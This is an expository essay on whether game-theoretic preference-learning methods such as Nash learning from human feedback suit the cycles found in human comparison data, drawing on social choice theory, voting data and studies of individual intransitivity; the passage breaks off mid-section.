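# Do Game-Theoretic Remedies Fit the Cycles in Human Preference Data?

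## What a preference cycle is, and how preference learning came to be posed as a game

Developers of language models often ask people to compare two responses to the same prompt, then train the model toward the responses people chose. Most such methods assume that each response has a hidden score, which the choices reflect. A preference cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, violates that assumption. Cycles can also include more than three options. A family of training methods developed since 2023 addresses cycles by dropping the score, treating the comparisons as payoffs in a two-player game, and having the model play against itself.

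Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to take a job in another city, and the chatbot offers three responses. Response A lists reasons for and against, B recommends taking the job, and C asks the user some questions first. Two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each cell below gives the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the row response to the column response.

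| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **B** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **C** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A score r that agreed with these majorities would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A). The ordering of numbers is transitive, so the first two inequalities imply r(A) > r(C), which contradicts the third. More data or a larger network would not help, because no numerical score can match intransitive majorities.

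### From comparisons to a reward model

Preference learning starts with comparison labels, each of which records a prompt, two responses, and which response the annotator picked. Labels from many annotators give an estimate of the pairwise preference table, which lists, for every pair of responses, the probability P(y ≻ y′) that a random annotator prefers y to y′. The margin of y over y′ is P(y ≻ y′) − P(y′ ≻ y), so a tie has a margin of zero. In the example, A has a margin of 1/3 over B. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that most of the methods they survey take only this table as input. Those methods cannot use information that the table leaves out, such as which annotator gave which answer.

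A policy is the rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses; here it is usually the language model. A reward model is a learned function that gives each response one score. To fit scores to comparisons, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y)))

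Equal scores give a probability of 1/2, and a lead of log 2 (about 0.69) gives 2/3. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded labels most probable.

The formula cannot fit the table above. If A's score exceeds B's by log 2 and B's exceeds C's by log 2, then A's exceeds C's by log 4, and the model predicts that 4/5 of annotators prefer A to C. In the table, only 1/3 do. Since the three responses occupy symmetrical places in the cycle, the best fit gives them all the same score and predicts 1/2 for every pair, even though each pair has a two-to-one majority.

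The reward model then feeds the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a loop of two phases: collect comparisons and fit the reward model, then train the policy to score highly on it. They trace the modern form to two groups that introduced preference-based reinforcement learning independently in 2011. For language models the second phase usually maximizes

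expected reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy π has moved from the starting model π_base. A large β makes movement cheap. Halpern and colleagues point out that even a small gap in score can then shift a large amount of probability. So a three-way tie is unlikely to stay one in practice. Noise in the sample puts one response slightly ahead, and training pushes the policy toward it.

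### The preference game

The alternative keeps the table and treats it as a game. Two players see the same prompt, each submits a response, and the first player wins with probability P(y ≻ y′). The idea is older than its use on language models. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) connects it to work on "dueling" from 2012, which researchers had mostly applied to bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses from a set of options. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) applied it to a language model that summarizes text and gave the approach its name, NLHF. Swamy and colleagues called their method self-play preference optimization (SPO) and tested it on simulated control tasks.

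Language models sample their responses from a distribution, so the game needs a payoff for whole policies. Munos and colleagues define this payoff, P(π ≻ π′), as the average of P(y ≻ y′) over prompts and over responses y drawn from π and y′ drawn from π′. For example, if one policy answers A three quarters of the time and B one quarter, and another always answers C, the first wins with probability 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/12, so annotators on average prefer the second.

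The training target is the policy that solves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

The solution is the policy with the best worst-case result, meaning its result against whichever opponent does best against it.

For any pair of responses, P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1, since an annotator who does not pick one picks the other. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) writes this for the whole table as P + Pᵀ = 11ᵀ, where Pᵀ is the table with rows and columns exchanged and 11ᵀ is a table full of ones. Averaging preserves this sum, so when one player's payoff is p, the other's is 1 − p however they play, and the game is constant-sum. Swamy and colleagues instead use the margin, 2P − 1, as the payoff, which makes the sum zero without changing which policies are best.

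Neither player has an advantage, because both choose from the same responses under the same rule. If one player can guarantee a given win probability, the other can too, so neither can guarantee more than 1/2. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some policy does guarantee 1/2. When both players use such a policy, they are at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

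Rock-paper-scissors is a familiar example. If one player always throws rock, the other gains by switching to paper, after which the first gains by switching to scissors, and so on. A player who mixes the three signs unevenly can also be exploited. The switching stops only when both players throw each sign a third of the time, because every throw then does equally well and neither player can gain by changing.

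The job-offer example has the same equilibrium. Against a policy that gives A, B and C a third each, every response wins exactly half the time. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) contains a cycle with the same margins, and its matrix is that of rock-paper-scissors with every entry divided by three. Dividing the entries doesn't change the equilibrium, but it reduces how often a fixed choice can lose. A player who always throws rock can lose every round, while a policy that always answers A loses at most two times in three.

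Developers would train toward a modified version of the game. Munos and colleagues penalize each player for moving away from a reference model, much as RLHF does, and prove that the modified game has exactly one equilibrium. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same objective to diffusion models, which are commonly used to generate images, and gives the same reason, that Bradley-Terry imposes transitivity.

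### What the two founding papers give as their reason

Munos and colleagues point out that a model that takes both responses as input can express a cycle, unlike a reward model. They are cautious about whether people have intransitive preferences, treating this as a long-studied question and citing Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments on individual choice. They add that pooling people's preferences can produce a cycle even if each person's preferences are transitive, and they construct an example of three people whose consistent rankings combine to give exactly the table in the job-offer example.

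Swamy and colleagues are firmer, arguing that assuming a reward function means assuming a total order, which "contradicts what psychology tells us about actual human decision making". They cite Tversky again, along with a 1970 piece by Martin Gardner. Munos and colleagues cite a Gardner article from that year, but it is about nontransitive dice, a probability puzzle that gives no evidence about people's choices. The psychology is also unsettled. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals was lacking. Swamy and colleagues also argue that preferences are unlikely to stay transitive when pooled across raters, citing a 1954 article by Kenneth May. Kirchsteiger and Puppe (1996) list the same article next to Tversky's when discussing a single decision maker, so it has been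 cited in discussions of both individuals and groups.

Both papers also give other reasons for their approach. Munos and colleagues note that a fitted reward depends on which responses the developers happened to sample, whereas the true preference table does not. That is a good reason to learn the table, but it does not by itself justify looking for the equilibrium.

They argue for the equilibrium on grounds of diversity. They imagine three types of annotator in nearly equal numbers, whose pooled preferences form a cycle. If the first type is slightly rarer than the others, the reward-maximizing policy always gives one response; if it is slightly more common, the policy always gives a different one. The equilibrium gives each response a probability close to one third, and these probabilities change smoothly as the population changes. The point about stability is fair, but the example is an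 odd way to represent a pool of individually consistent people. An annotator of the first type is indifferent between responses 1 and 3 and between 3 and 2, but strictly prefers 2 to 1, so no way of scoring the responses fits even that one person's preferences.

Swamy and colleagues illustrate the worry about diversity with two options, each the favourite of half the raters. Training on a reward model that errs slightly toward one option will produce a policy that almost always gives that option. This example has no cycle, and it is not clear that the game helps much. At an exact tie, every policy is an equilibrium of the unmodified game, including one that always gives the same answer. If the split is 51 percent to 49, the only equilibrium is to always give the majority's favourite.

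### Three kinds of cycle

The claim that individuals have cyclic preferences is independent of the claim that pooling individuals produces cycles. A group can produce a cycle even when each member's preferences are consistent, and a single person's preferences can be cyclic on their own. Repeated choices by the same person bear on the first claim, while the distribution of rankings across many people bears on the second.

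The pairwise preference table does not distinguish disagreement between people from variation in each person's own choices. A figure of 2/3 for A over B may mean that two people in three always prefer A, or that everybody picks A two times out of three. The equilibrium is the same in both cases because it is computed from the table alone. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a related result by Qin and colleagues that, when annotators differ, pairwise comparisons alone are not enough to identify the types of annotator and how common each is, and rankings of three or more responses are needed.

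That same paper shows how easily the two claims are confused. It explains cycles by the fact that different attributes dominate different comparisons, which could explain why one person's choices form a cycle, and it names NLHF as the formal treatment. It treats disagreement between annotators as a separate problem. Halpern and colleagues instead introduce NLHF as a response to cycles that arise from averaging the preferences of people who are each consistent.

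Cycles also occur without preferences. In rock-paper-scissors, the rules alone determine that rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. In more complex games too, one strategy can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first.

Munos and colleagues give an example close to this kind, although they present it as one of nontransitive preference. Responses are the numbers 1 to 9, and everyone agrees that higher is better. One policy draws with equal probability from 2, 4 and 9, another from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. The policies form a cycle even though the responses are fully ordered. If a player may choose any policy, the cycle no longer matters, because always submitting 9 never loses.

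Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How vicious are cycles of intransitive choice*, sorted intransitive choice into roughly the same three classes. In the first, a rule with an ethical justification produces the cycle, typically when someone chooses for a group. In the second, the rule has a practical justification, typically when a person weighs several attributes. The third covers contexts, often competitive ones, where an option's value depends on the rejected alternatives.

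An equilibrium is easy to justify for competitive cycles, because the opponent may adapt and a player at equilibrium gives the opponent nothing to exploit. A chatbot that answers a question about a job offer has no such opponent. The training method introduces the second player in the preference game, and annotators who disagree, or one annotator who wavers, are not trying to beat the model. Does one remedy suit all three kinds of cycle, or does the equilibrium need a different justification for each?

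## Cycles made by pooling annotators who are each consistent

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that majority votes can form a cycle when voters disagree in a particular pattern, even if every voter has a consistent ranking. Social scientists call this Condorcet's paradox.

### A worked example

Suppose 40 percent of annotators rank the three responses to the job-offer question in the order A, B, C. Another 35 percent rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25 percent rank them C, A, B.

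To find P(A ≻ B), add up the shares of annotators who place A above B. The 40 percent do, and so do the 25 percent who put C first, which gives 0.65. For B over C the shares are 40 and 35 percent, which gives 0.75. For C over A they are 35 and 25 percent, which gives 0.60. The full pairwise preference table is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| **B** | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
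| **C** | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A, although no individual annotator's preferences form a cycle.

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) analyze the same population with arbitrary group shares in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*. Exactly one group disagrees with each link of the cycle, so the probability of a link is 1 minus that group's share. For example, only the 35 percent group ranks B above A, so A beats B with probability 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. Each link therefore has majority support whenever every group makes up less than half of the population. If the first group grew past half, a majority would prefer A to C, and the cycle would disappear.

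### How strong a pooled cycle can be

Pooling consistent annotators can only produce fairly weak cycles. Suppose the cycle is A over B, B over C and C over A. An annotator with a strict ranking can't match all three links, because they form a cycle. The annotator can't reject all three either, because the reversed links (B over A, C over B and A over C) also form a cycle. So every annotator matches one or two of the links.

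Now average that count over the population. Each link's probability is the share of annotators who satisfy it, so the average count equals the sum of the three probabilities:

1 ≤ P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) + P(C ≻ A) ≤ 2

For a cycle of k links, the same argument gives an upper limit of k − 1 on the sum. The 40/35/25 population reaches this limit (0.65 + 0.75 + 0.60 = 2) because every annotator satisfies two of the three links. Annotators who rank some responses as equal don't change the limit, as long as their ties are transitive. Counting each tie as a half is the same as breaking it with a coin toss, which leaves a strict ranking.

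When each voter is consistent, the three majority shares in a three-way cycle sum to at most 2, so the smallest is at most 2/3. MacIver (2017) therefore notes in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?* that a group that acts only on majorities above two thirds can never run into a three-way cycle. With N options, the threshold rises to 1 − 1/N. Majorities reach this threshold if voters divide equally among the N rankings made by repeatedly moving the top option to the bottom.

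The ceiling of 2/3 applies only to the weakest link. One majority can be nearly unanimous if the other two are nearly tied, as with shares of 49, 49 and 2 percent, which give links of 0.51, 0.98 and 0.51. *Collective Choice Theory in Collaborative Computing*, which discusses a 1964 paper by Usiskin on the same question, states that no cycle could exist if one of the probabilities were above 2/3. That is too strong, since B beats C with probability 0.75 in the earlier example.

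In rock-paper-scissors, every link has probability 1, so the three probabilities sum to 3. No population of transitive annotators can produce that cycle. The job-offer table in the previous section is the strongest evenly balanced three-way cycle such a population can produce.

The limit can also be used to test data. If three links sum to more than 2 by a margin that sampling error can't explain, at least some of the annotators are not choosing by a consistent ranking. The test is valid only if the same population judged all three pairs. If one pool of annotators compares A with B and a different pool compares B with C, the sum can exceed 2 even if every annotator is consistent. Passing the test doesn't show that the annotators are consistent. For three responses, some mix of consistent rankings can reproduce any table whose links sum to between 1 and 2, but identical people who each waver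 could also produce it.

### The examples in the two founding papers

Swamy and colleagues introduce their game with a small table of preferences over options a, b, c and d. They present these preferences as coming from a population of raters. An entry is 1 when the first option is preferred, −1 when the second is, and 0 for a tie. The paper notes that a beats c, c beats d, and d beats a. If the entries are margins, a 1 means that every rater prefers the first option. The margins around the cycle then sum to 3, so consistent raters could not have produced this table.

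On a looser reading, a 1 means only that a majority prefers one option to the other. Condorcet's population could produce such a table, but the table would omit the sizes of the majorities, which affect the equilibrium. In the 40/35/25 example, a game played with only the majority signs has an equilibrium of one third each, while a game played with the margins gives A 50 percent, B 20 percent and C 30 percent. The text around the table doesn't settle which reading is right, because it describes half the group preferring a to d and half preferring d to a. That would be a tie, whereas the table needs d to beat a. This doesn't undermine the paper's general claim that pooling can create cycles, but the preferences in its example are as strong as the results of a competitive game, and pooled preferences are weaker than that.

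The three inconsistent annotator types in Munos and colleagues, each with one strict preference and two ties, pass the test. The pooled cycle runs from response 2 to 1 to 3 and back to 2. Each type contributes 1 on one link and 1/2 on each of the other two, so the total is 2 however the types are mixed.

Annotators who use ordinary rankings can replace these unusual ones. A person who used the ranking 2, 1, 3 half the time and 3, 2, 1 the other half would give the same answers on average as the first type, who always prefers 2 to 1. Replacing the other two types in the same way leaves only three rankings (2, 1, 3, then 3, 2, 1, and 1, 3, 2), each with a third of the weight when the types are equally common. This is Condorcet's population with the labels changed, so the pooled table is a fair example of a cycle among consistent people, even though the original annotators are not consistent.

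### How often random rankings produce a cycle

To estimate how common such populations are, voting theorists traditionally assume that each voter independently draws a ranking, with every ranking equally likely. They call this assumption impartial culture.

Three annotators can each rank three responses in 6 ways, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. In a majority cycle, at least two annotators must agree with each of the three links, which makes at least six agreements in total. A consistent annotator can agree with at most two links, so each must disagree with exactly one, and each with a different one. That leaves three particular rankings, which the annotators can hold in 6 orders. The cycle in the opposite direction gives another 6. If all combinations are equally likely, the probability of a cycle is 12/216, or 1 in 18, about 5.6 percent.

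For large groups, *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) sets out a calculation that goes back to Guilbaud in 1952. Code each link as +1 if the majority goes along with it and −1 if it goes against, and call the codes x, y and z. The majorities form a cycle when all three codes are equal, and the expression

¼ (1 + xy + yz + xz)

equals 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The probability of a cycle is therefore the average of this expression. For a single annotator, the average of xy over the six rankings is −1/3, because someone who agrees with one link is less likely to agree with the next. For the majorities of a very large group, the central limit theorem turns this into −(2/π) arcsin(1/3), or about −0.22. The probability of a cycle comes to ¼ (1 − 0.65), about 8.8 percent. If the three majorities were unrelated coin tosses, it would be 25 percent.

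Other assumptions give similar figures. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) treats every division of the population among the six rankings as equally likely and obtains exactly 1/16. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) simulated the same probability in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, found it to be about 6 percent, and concluded that it is not small even with three responses.

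### Why uniformly random rankings are unrealistic

Under impartial culture, no response is better than any other. A reply with an obvious factual error is as likely to come first as a correct one, and the population is split exactly 50-50 on every pair. Each majority in a sample therefore depends only on who happened to be sampled, however many annotators there are.

Even a slight departure from an even split changes this. If 51 percent of the population prefers A to B, a random sample of 10,000 annotators will show a majority for A about 98 percent of the time. Larger samples will almost always match the population's majorities, so cycles persist in them only if the population itself is cyclic, as in the 40/35/25 example. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman argue in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* that impartial culture is the worst case, but this can be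 true only if populations that are already cyclic are excluded.

The table below gives the probability of a cycle in a randomly drawn panel, for two panel sizes and three populations. In the second population, the pairwise probabilities fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with each response's score log 2 above the next.

| Population | 3 annotators | 101 annotators |
|---|---|---|
| All rankings equally likely | 5.6% | 8.7% |
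| Bradley-Terry, scores log 2 apart | 2.5% | below 0.1% |
| 40/35/25 | 21% | about 98% |

A small panel can miss a real cycle or show one that doesn't exist in the population. Three annotators from the cyclic population show the cycle only about one time in five. Three annotators from the Bradley-Terry population sometimes produce a cycle, even though a reward model would describe that population perfectly.

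*The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) keeps the impartial culture assumption but considers only cases where every pairwise vote is nearly tied. It finds that the risk of a cycle rises to what it would be if each vote were decided by a coin toss, which is one in four with three options. Near-ties are plausible between two polished answers from the same model. But a cycle made of near-ties matters less, because whichever response the developers choose, only a little over half of the annotators would prefer the one that beats it.

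### What happens with many responses

A language model can produce a practically unlimited number of responses to a prompt, while elections have few candidates and many voters. Liu and colleagues study this reversed situation, with a fixed panel of m annotators, at least three, and a growing number n of responses. Under impartial culture they prove that the probability of at least one cycle is at least

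1 − c₁ e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability approaches 1 exponentially fast as responses are added.

To see why, suppose we divide the responses into separate groups of three. Under impartial culture, the order within one group gives no information about the order within another, so cycles occur independently across groups. With three annotators, the probability that no group contains a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3), where n is the number of responses. The chance of a cycle is therefore at least about 44 percent with 30 responses and about 90 percent with 120. Looking at groups of three loses little, because Liu and colleagues also show that, when there are no ties, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three.

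The paper acknowledges that uniform rankings can be unrealistic and extends the result to what it calls the Luce model. Each response has a positive weight, and an annotator builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing the next response from those remaining, with probability proportional to weight. Better responses have larger weights, so they tend to be drawn earlier. If all the weights lie between two fixed positive limits, a cycle again becomes nearly certain as the number of responses grows.

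This theorem is a much weaker argument against reward models than it seems. Consider two responses with weights λ₁ and λ₂. The annotator ranks whichever response they draw earlier above the other, and response 1 is drawn before response 2 with probability λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂). That is the Bradley-Terry formula, with each score equal to the logarithm of the weight. So the population in this theorem has no cycles, and a reward model can represent its pairwise preference table exactly. The cycles appear because a small panel is a noisy sample, and with enough responses the noise is bound to produce one. The constants in the theorem depend on the size of the panel. For a fixed set of responses with different weights, enlarging the panel makes the cycles disappear.

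Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models can't accurately capture human preferences and that developers need to model pairwise preferences directly. This conclusion follows for the majorities of those annotators. But annotators usually stand in for a wider public, and in that case a model that reproduced every cycle in their votes would be fitting noise.

A cycle can also leave out the best response. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which the first three form a cycle, but majorities of 51 to 53 percent prefer the fourth to each of them. The fourth is a Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each other option, and the equilibrium is to always give it. The case for the game approach therefore depends on how often no Condorcet winner exists.

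Random models also predict that a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as options are added. In *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022), Sauermann shows that for an odd number of voters under impartial culture, the chance of a winner among n options falls roughly as 1/√n with three voters, and the rate approaches 1/n as the number of voters grows. Liu and colleagues show that the same rates hold for their weighted model, apart from logarithmic factors. The limits on that model's weights matter because they give every response a real chance against the best one, however many responses there are. Suppose the best response has four-to-one odds against every rival. A majority of three annotators will still prefer any given rival about 10 percent of the time, so among hundreds of rivals some will probably win. If most of the added responses were plainly bad, they would do much less to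 reduce the best one's chance of beating every rival.

### How often cycles appear in elections and surveys

Elections provide the most extensive evidence on real populations. Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, reviewed the studies available then and judged the paradox's practical relevance still unsettled. The largest study since, Barbaro and Kurella (2025), *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, covers 253 elections in 59 countries. It uses surveys in which more than 424,000 respondents rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and converts each person's ratings into a ranking. Rankings derived from numerical ratings are always transitive, so any cycle in these data must come from pooling respondents. For the same reason, the study can't measure inconsistency within individuals.

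In 212 parliamentary elections, Barbaro and Kurella found no case where a cycle prevented a Condorcet winner. In 41 presidential elections they found one, Peru in 2011. To check for sampling error, they redrew each survey 10,000 times from its own respondents. About 74 percent of the redrawn Peruvian samples had no cycle, and the cycle disappeared when they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups. Four elections had cycles below the winner, which would not affect who won.

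They attribute the rarity of cycles to the way political preferences are organized. If parties sit on a line from left to right and each voter prefers parties closer to their own position, majority cycles cannot occur. The middle party of any three is then never anyone's last choice, whereas each response in the 40/35/25 example comes last for one of the groups. Real voters don't fit a single line perfectly, but their preferences seem orderly enough to make cycles rare. In theory, a Condorcet winner is unlikely when preferences vary along several independent dimensions, except under demanding symmetry conditions. The near-absence of cycles therefore suggests that political opinion has fewer effective dimensions than it might.

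Liu and colleagues support their claim that cycles occur in real data by citing *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001), which reports a cycle in a poll on Danish voters' preferred prime minister. Kurrild-Klitgaard presented it as an exception, noting that earlier research had found few real examples, and none in a large electorate. Cycles in elections often involve narrow margins. In a 2022 school-director race in Oakland, California, one candidate in the cycle beat another by 11,370 votes to 11,322.

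Outside politics, the results are more mixed. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) counts any collection of rankings as an election, including Formula 1 seasons and the Tour de France. In 86 percent of its elections, one option beats every other, and in another 8 percent, some option is unbeaten but tied with at least one rival. The remaining 6 percent have no unbeaten option. Among rankings of cities that share is 35 percent, so the rate in one kind of data is a poor guide to the rate in another. Chatbot responses can differ in accuracy, length, tone and caution, and annotators may weigh these differently, so there is no strong reason to expect the responses to fall along one line as political parties roughly do.

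Group size also makes it hard to apply the election results. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) notes that there is too little research to know how common cycles are at different scales, and that most of it concerns large elections. A single prompt may have labels from only a handful of annotators. Online polls are perhaps the closest comparison. Andrew Myers, who runs a voting website, analysed 10,354 non-political polls and reported cycles in about 17 percent of those with at least 10 votes, 2.1 percent of those with at least 100, and 1.2 percent of those with at least 300. The polls differed in subject as well as size, so the comparison is not controlled. But sampling noise would produce a steep fall like this, whereas cycles in populations like the 40/35/25 one would appear more reliably with more votes.

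## Cycles in one person's choices

A single annotator can also produce a cycle if they compare two responses feature by feature instead of giving each an overall value and picking the higher one. Psychologists and economists have described several such ways of comparing, and since the 1950s they have disagreed about how often people's preferences really form cycles.

### Ways of comparing that lead to cycles

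One person's choices can form a cycle if they ignore small differences. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise. If two candidates' IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the higher score, and otherwise picks the candidate with more experience. Suppose X, Y and Z score 120, 122 and 124, and have six, four and two years of experience. The employer prefers X to Y and Y to Z for their experience, because both gaps in IQ are too small to count. But X and Z are 4 points apart, so the employer prefers Z to X. Tversky calls this rule a lexicographic semiorder. An annotator could form a cycle in the same way by choosing the more accurate response when the difference in accuracy is large, and the shorter response when it is small.

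People can also choose by counting attributes. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners. X was very intelligent, plain and well off; Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor; Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. A student who picks whoever is better on two of the three attributes prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which is Condorcet's paradox with attributes in place of voters. Seventeen students chose this way, and the other 45 gave consistent rankings.

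May's students also formed a cycle as a group, with 39 preferring X to Y, 57 preferring Y to Z, and 33 preferring Z to X. As fractions of the group, these sum to 2.08, slightly above the limit of 2 for consistent people. We can therefore tell from the pooled figures alone that some of the students were inconsistent.

A third way, which applies to gambles, is to choose whichever gamble is more likely to pay more. The mathematicians Steinhaus and Trybula showed in 1959 that this can produce a cycle. For example, it does so with three dice if die A has a 4 on four faces and a 1 on two, die B has a 3 on every face, and die C has a 5 on two faces and a 2 on four.

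- A beats B whenever A shows 4, which has probability 2/3.
- B beats C whenever C shows 2, which also has probability 2/3.
- C beats A whenever C shows 5 (probability 1/3), or when C shows 2 and A shows 1 (2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9), for a total of 5/9.

*Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) uses the same numbers as returns, in millions of dollars, on three investment portfolios. Someone who earns a bonus for outperforming a rival portfolio should prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. All three portfolios return $3 million on average, so someone who cared only about the expected return would be indifferent among them.

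To find the strongest cycle of this form, we can replace 2/3 with p, so that A shows 4 and C shows 2 with probability p each. Then A beats B and B beats C with probability p, and C beats A with probability 1 − p². The cycle is strongest when these probabilities are equal, so p² + p = 1 and p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Steinhaus and Trybula proved that in any cycle of three independent gambles, the smallest winning probability can't exceed this value. Every roll of the three dice puts them in a consistent order, so the winning probabilities have the same limit as pooled rankings. This limit doesn't apply to a person who follows the rule, because they pick the likelier winner every time, so their three choice probabilities sum to 3.

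Regret produces cycles in the opposite direction. In regret theory, which Loomes and Sugden proposed in 1982, people anticipate the regret they will feel if the option they turned down pays more, and that regret grows disproportionately with the size of the shortfall. In the following gambles, one random draw determines all three payoffs.

| Gamble | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
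| **K** | 7.50 | 7.50 | 1 |
| **L** | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| **M** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If a person weights each difference by its square, K's advantage over L is 0.3 × 4.5², about 6.1, while L's over K is 0.4 × 2.5² + 0.3 × 2², or 3.7, so the person prefers K. The same calculation favours L over M (10 to 2.4) and M over K (4.8 to 4.4). Someone who picks the gamble more likely to pay more would make the opposite choice in every pair. Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, report that in an experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden with these gambles, 28 people showed the regret cycle and one showed the reverse.

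Tversky's general account covers all of these rules. The chooser takes the difference between the two options on each attribute, converts it into an advantage for one of them, and adds up the advantages. If each advantage is proportional to the difference, the total equals one option's score minus the other's, and cycles are impossible. The employer breaks this proportionality by ignoring small differences, May's 17 students by counting all differences the same, whatever their size, and people who feel regret by giving large differences extra weight.

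He proved that with three or more attributes, only the proportional rule is transitive for every set of options. With two attributes, transitivity requires the rules for converting differences to have the same shape apart from a change of units. He also argued that people are more likely to compare attribute by attribute when they see the attributes one at a time, and more likely to form overall values when they see the options one at a time. Annotators usually see two responses side by side, which at least makes it easy to compare them point by point.

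### Tversky's experiments

Tversky tested whether he could produce reliable cycles, not how common they are. He made five gambles, a to e. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00, and each later gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, ending with an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each gamble's card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance as a shaded part of a disc, so participants could easily overlook a small difference in chance.

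He first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates. To qualify, a student had to choose the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs, but choose e over a. The eight who qualified returned for five weekly sessions, during which they chose between each pair of gambles 20 times.

For six of the eight participants, the majority choices between pairs of gambles formed a cycle, and for five of them the departure from transitivity was statistically significant. One participant chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent, but chose e over a 85 percent of the time.

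In another experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky kept the 15 who seemed to use a threshold on ability, then designed new applicants to suit their estimated thresholds. About 31 percent of the triples in their choices were intransitive, compared with the 20 percent expected from the best-fitting transitive probabilities.

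Tversky tested the people he selected again on fresh choices, so the screening doesn't undermine the claim that their choices were cyclic. But it does mean we can't use the experiments to estimate how many people have cyclic choices. Cycles also depend on the spacing of the options. Among 36 other students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles, but only 6 did when he doubled the differences in the chance of winning. Pairs of chatbot responses not designed to produce cycles may rarely have the right spacing.

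### Wavering between consistent rankings

People often give different answers to the same question, so researchers need to define transitivity in terms of probabilities. Let P(x, y) be the probability that a person chooses x over y. Suppose P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both at least 1/2.

- **Weak stochastic transitivity** requires P(x, z) to be at least 1/2.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity** requires P(x, z) to be at least as large as the larger of P(x, y) and P(y, z).

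The Bradley-Terry model always satisfies both weak and strong stochastic transitivity. A person who chooses A over B 80 percent of the time, B over C 60 percent, and A over C 70 percent satisfies only the weak condition. Bradley-Terry can't fit these choices exactly, even though they contain no cycle. So a poor fit to Bradley-Terry does not show that someone's preferences are cyclic.

Violating weak stochastic transitivity doesn't show this either. In the random preference model, which dates from the early 1960s, a person draws a new transitive ranking each time they choose and follows it without error. Butler and Pogrebna give the example of someone who is equally likely to draw XYZ, YZX or ZXY, the same rankings that Condorcet's population holds in equal shares. This person chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X two thirds of the time each, as in the job-offer table, which violates the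 condition even though every ranking they draw is transitive.

Since the person behaves like a population of consistent voters, the three probabilities can't sum to more than 2. This limit makes Tversky's data look less conclusive. The participant described above chose a over c 70 percent of the time, c over e 60 percent, and e over a 85 percent, which sums to 2.15. But with only 20 choices per pair, the standard error of the sum is about 0.17, so someone wavering between rankings could easily have produced these figures. Two other participants each have a triple that sums to 2.35, more than two standard errors above the limit. That is harder to attribute to chance, although it is the highest sum among each participant's ten triples.

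A person who thinks for longer may not waver this way. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* (Navarro-Martinez, Loomes and colleagues, 2018) models someone who draws several impressions of how much better one option is, averages them, and chooses once they are confident enough. This person always satisfies the weak condition, unlike the person who acts on a single impression, but does not always satisfy the strong one. If annotators behave like this, some of the cycles in their labels could come from rushing.

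### The dispute over the evidence

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) used this distinction to question whether individuals have intransitive preferences. They argued that earlier studies had relied on unsuitable tests, and that researchers should test whether a person's choices could have come from some distribution over consistent rankings.

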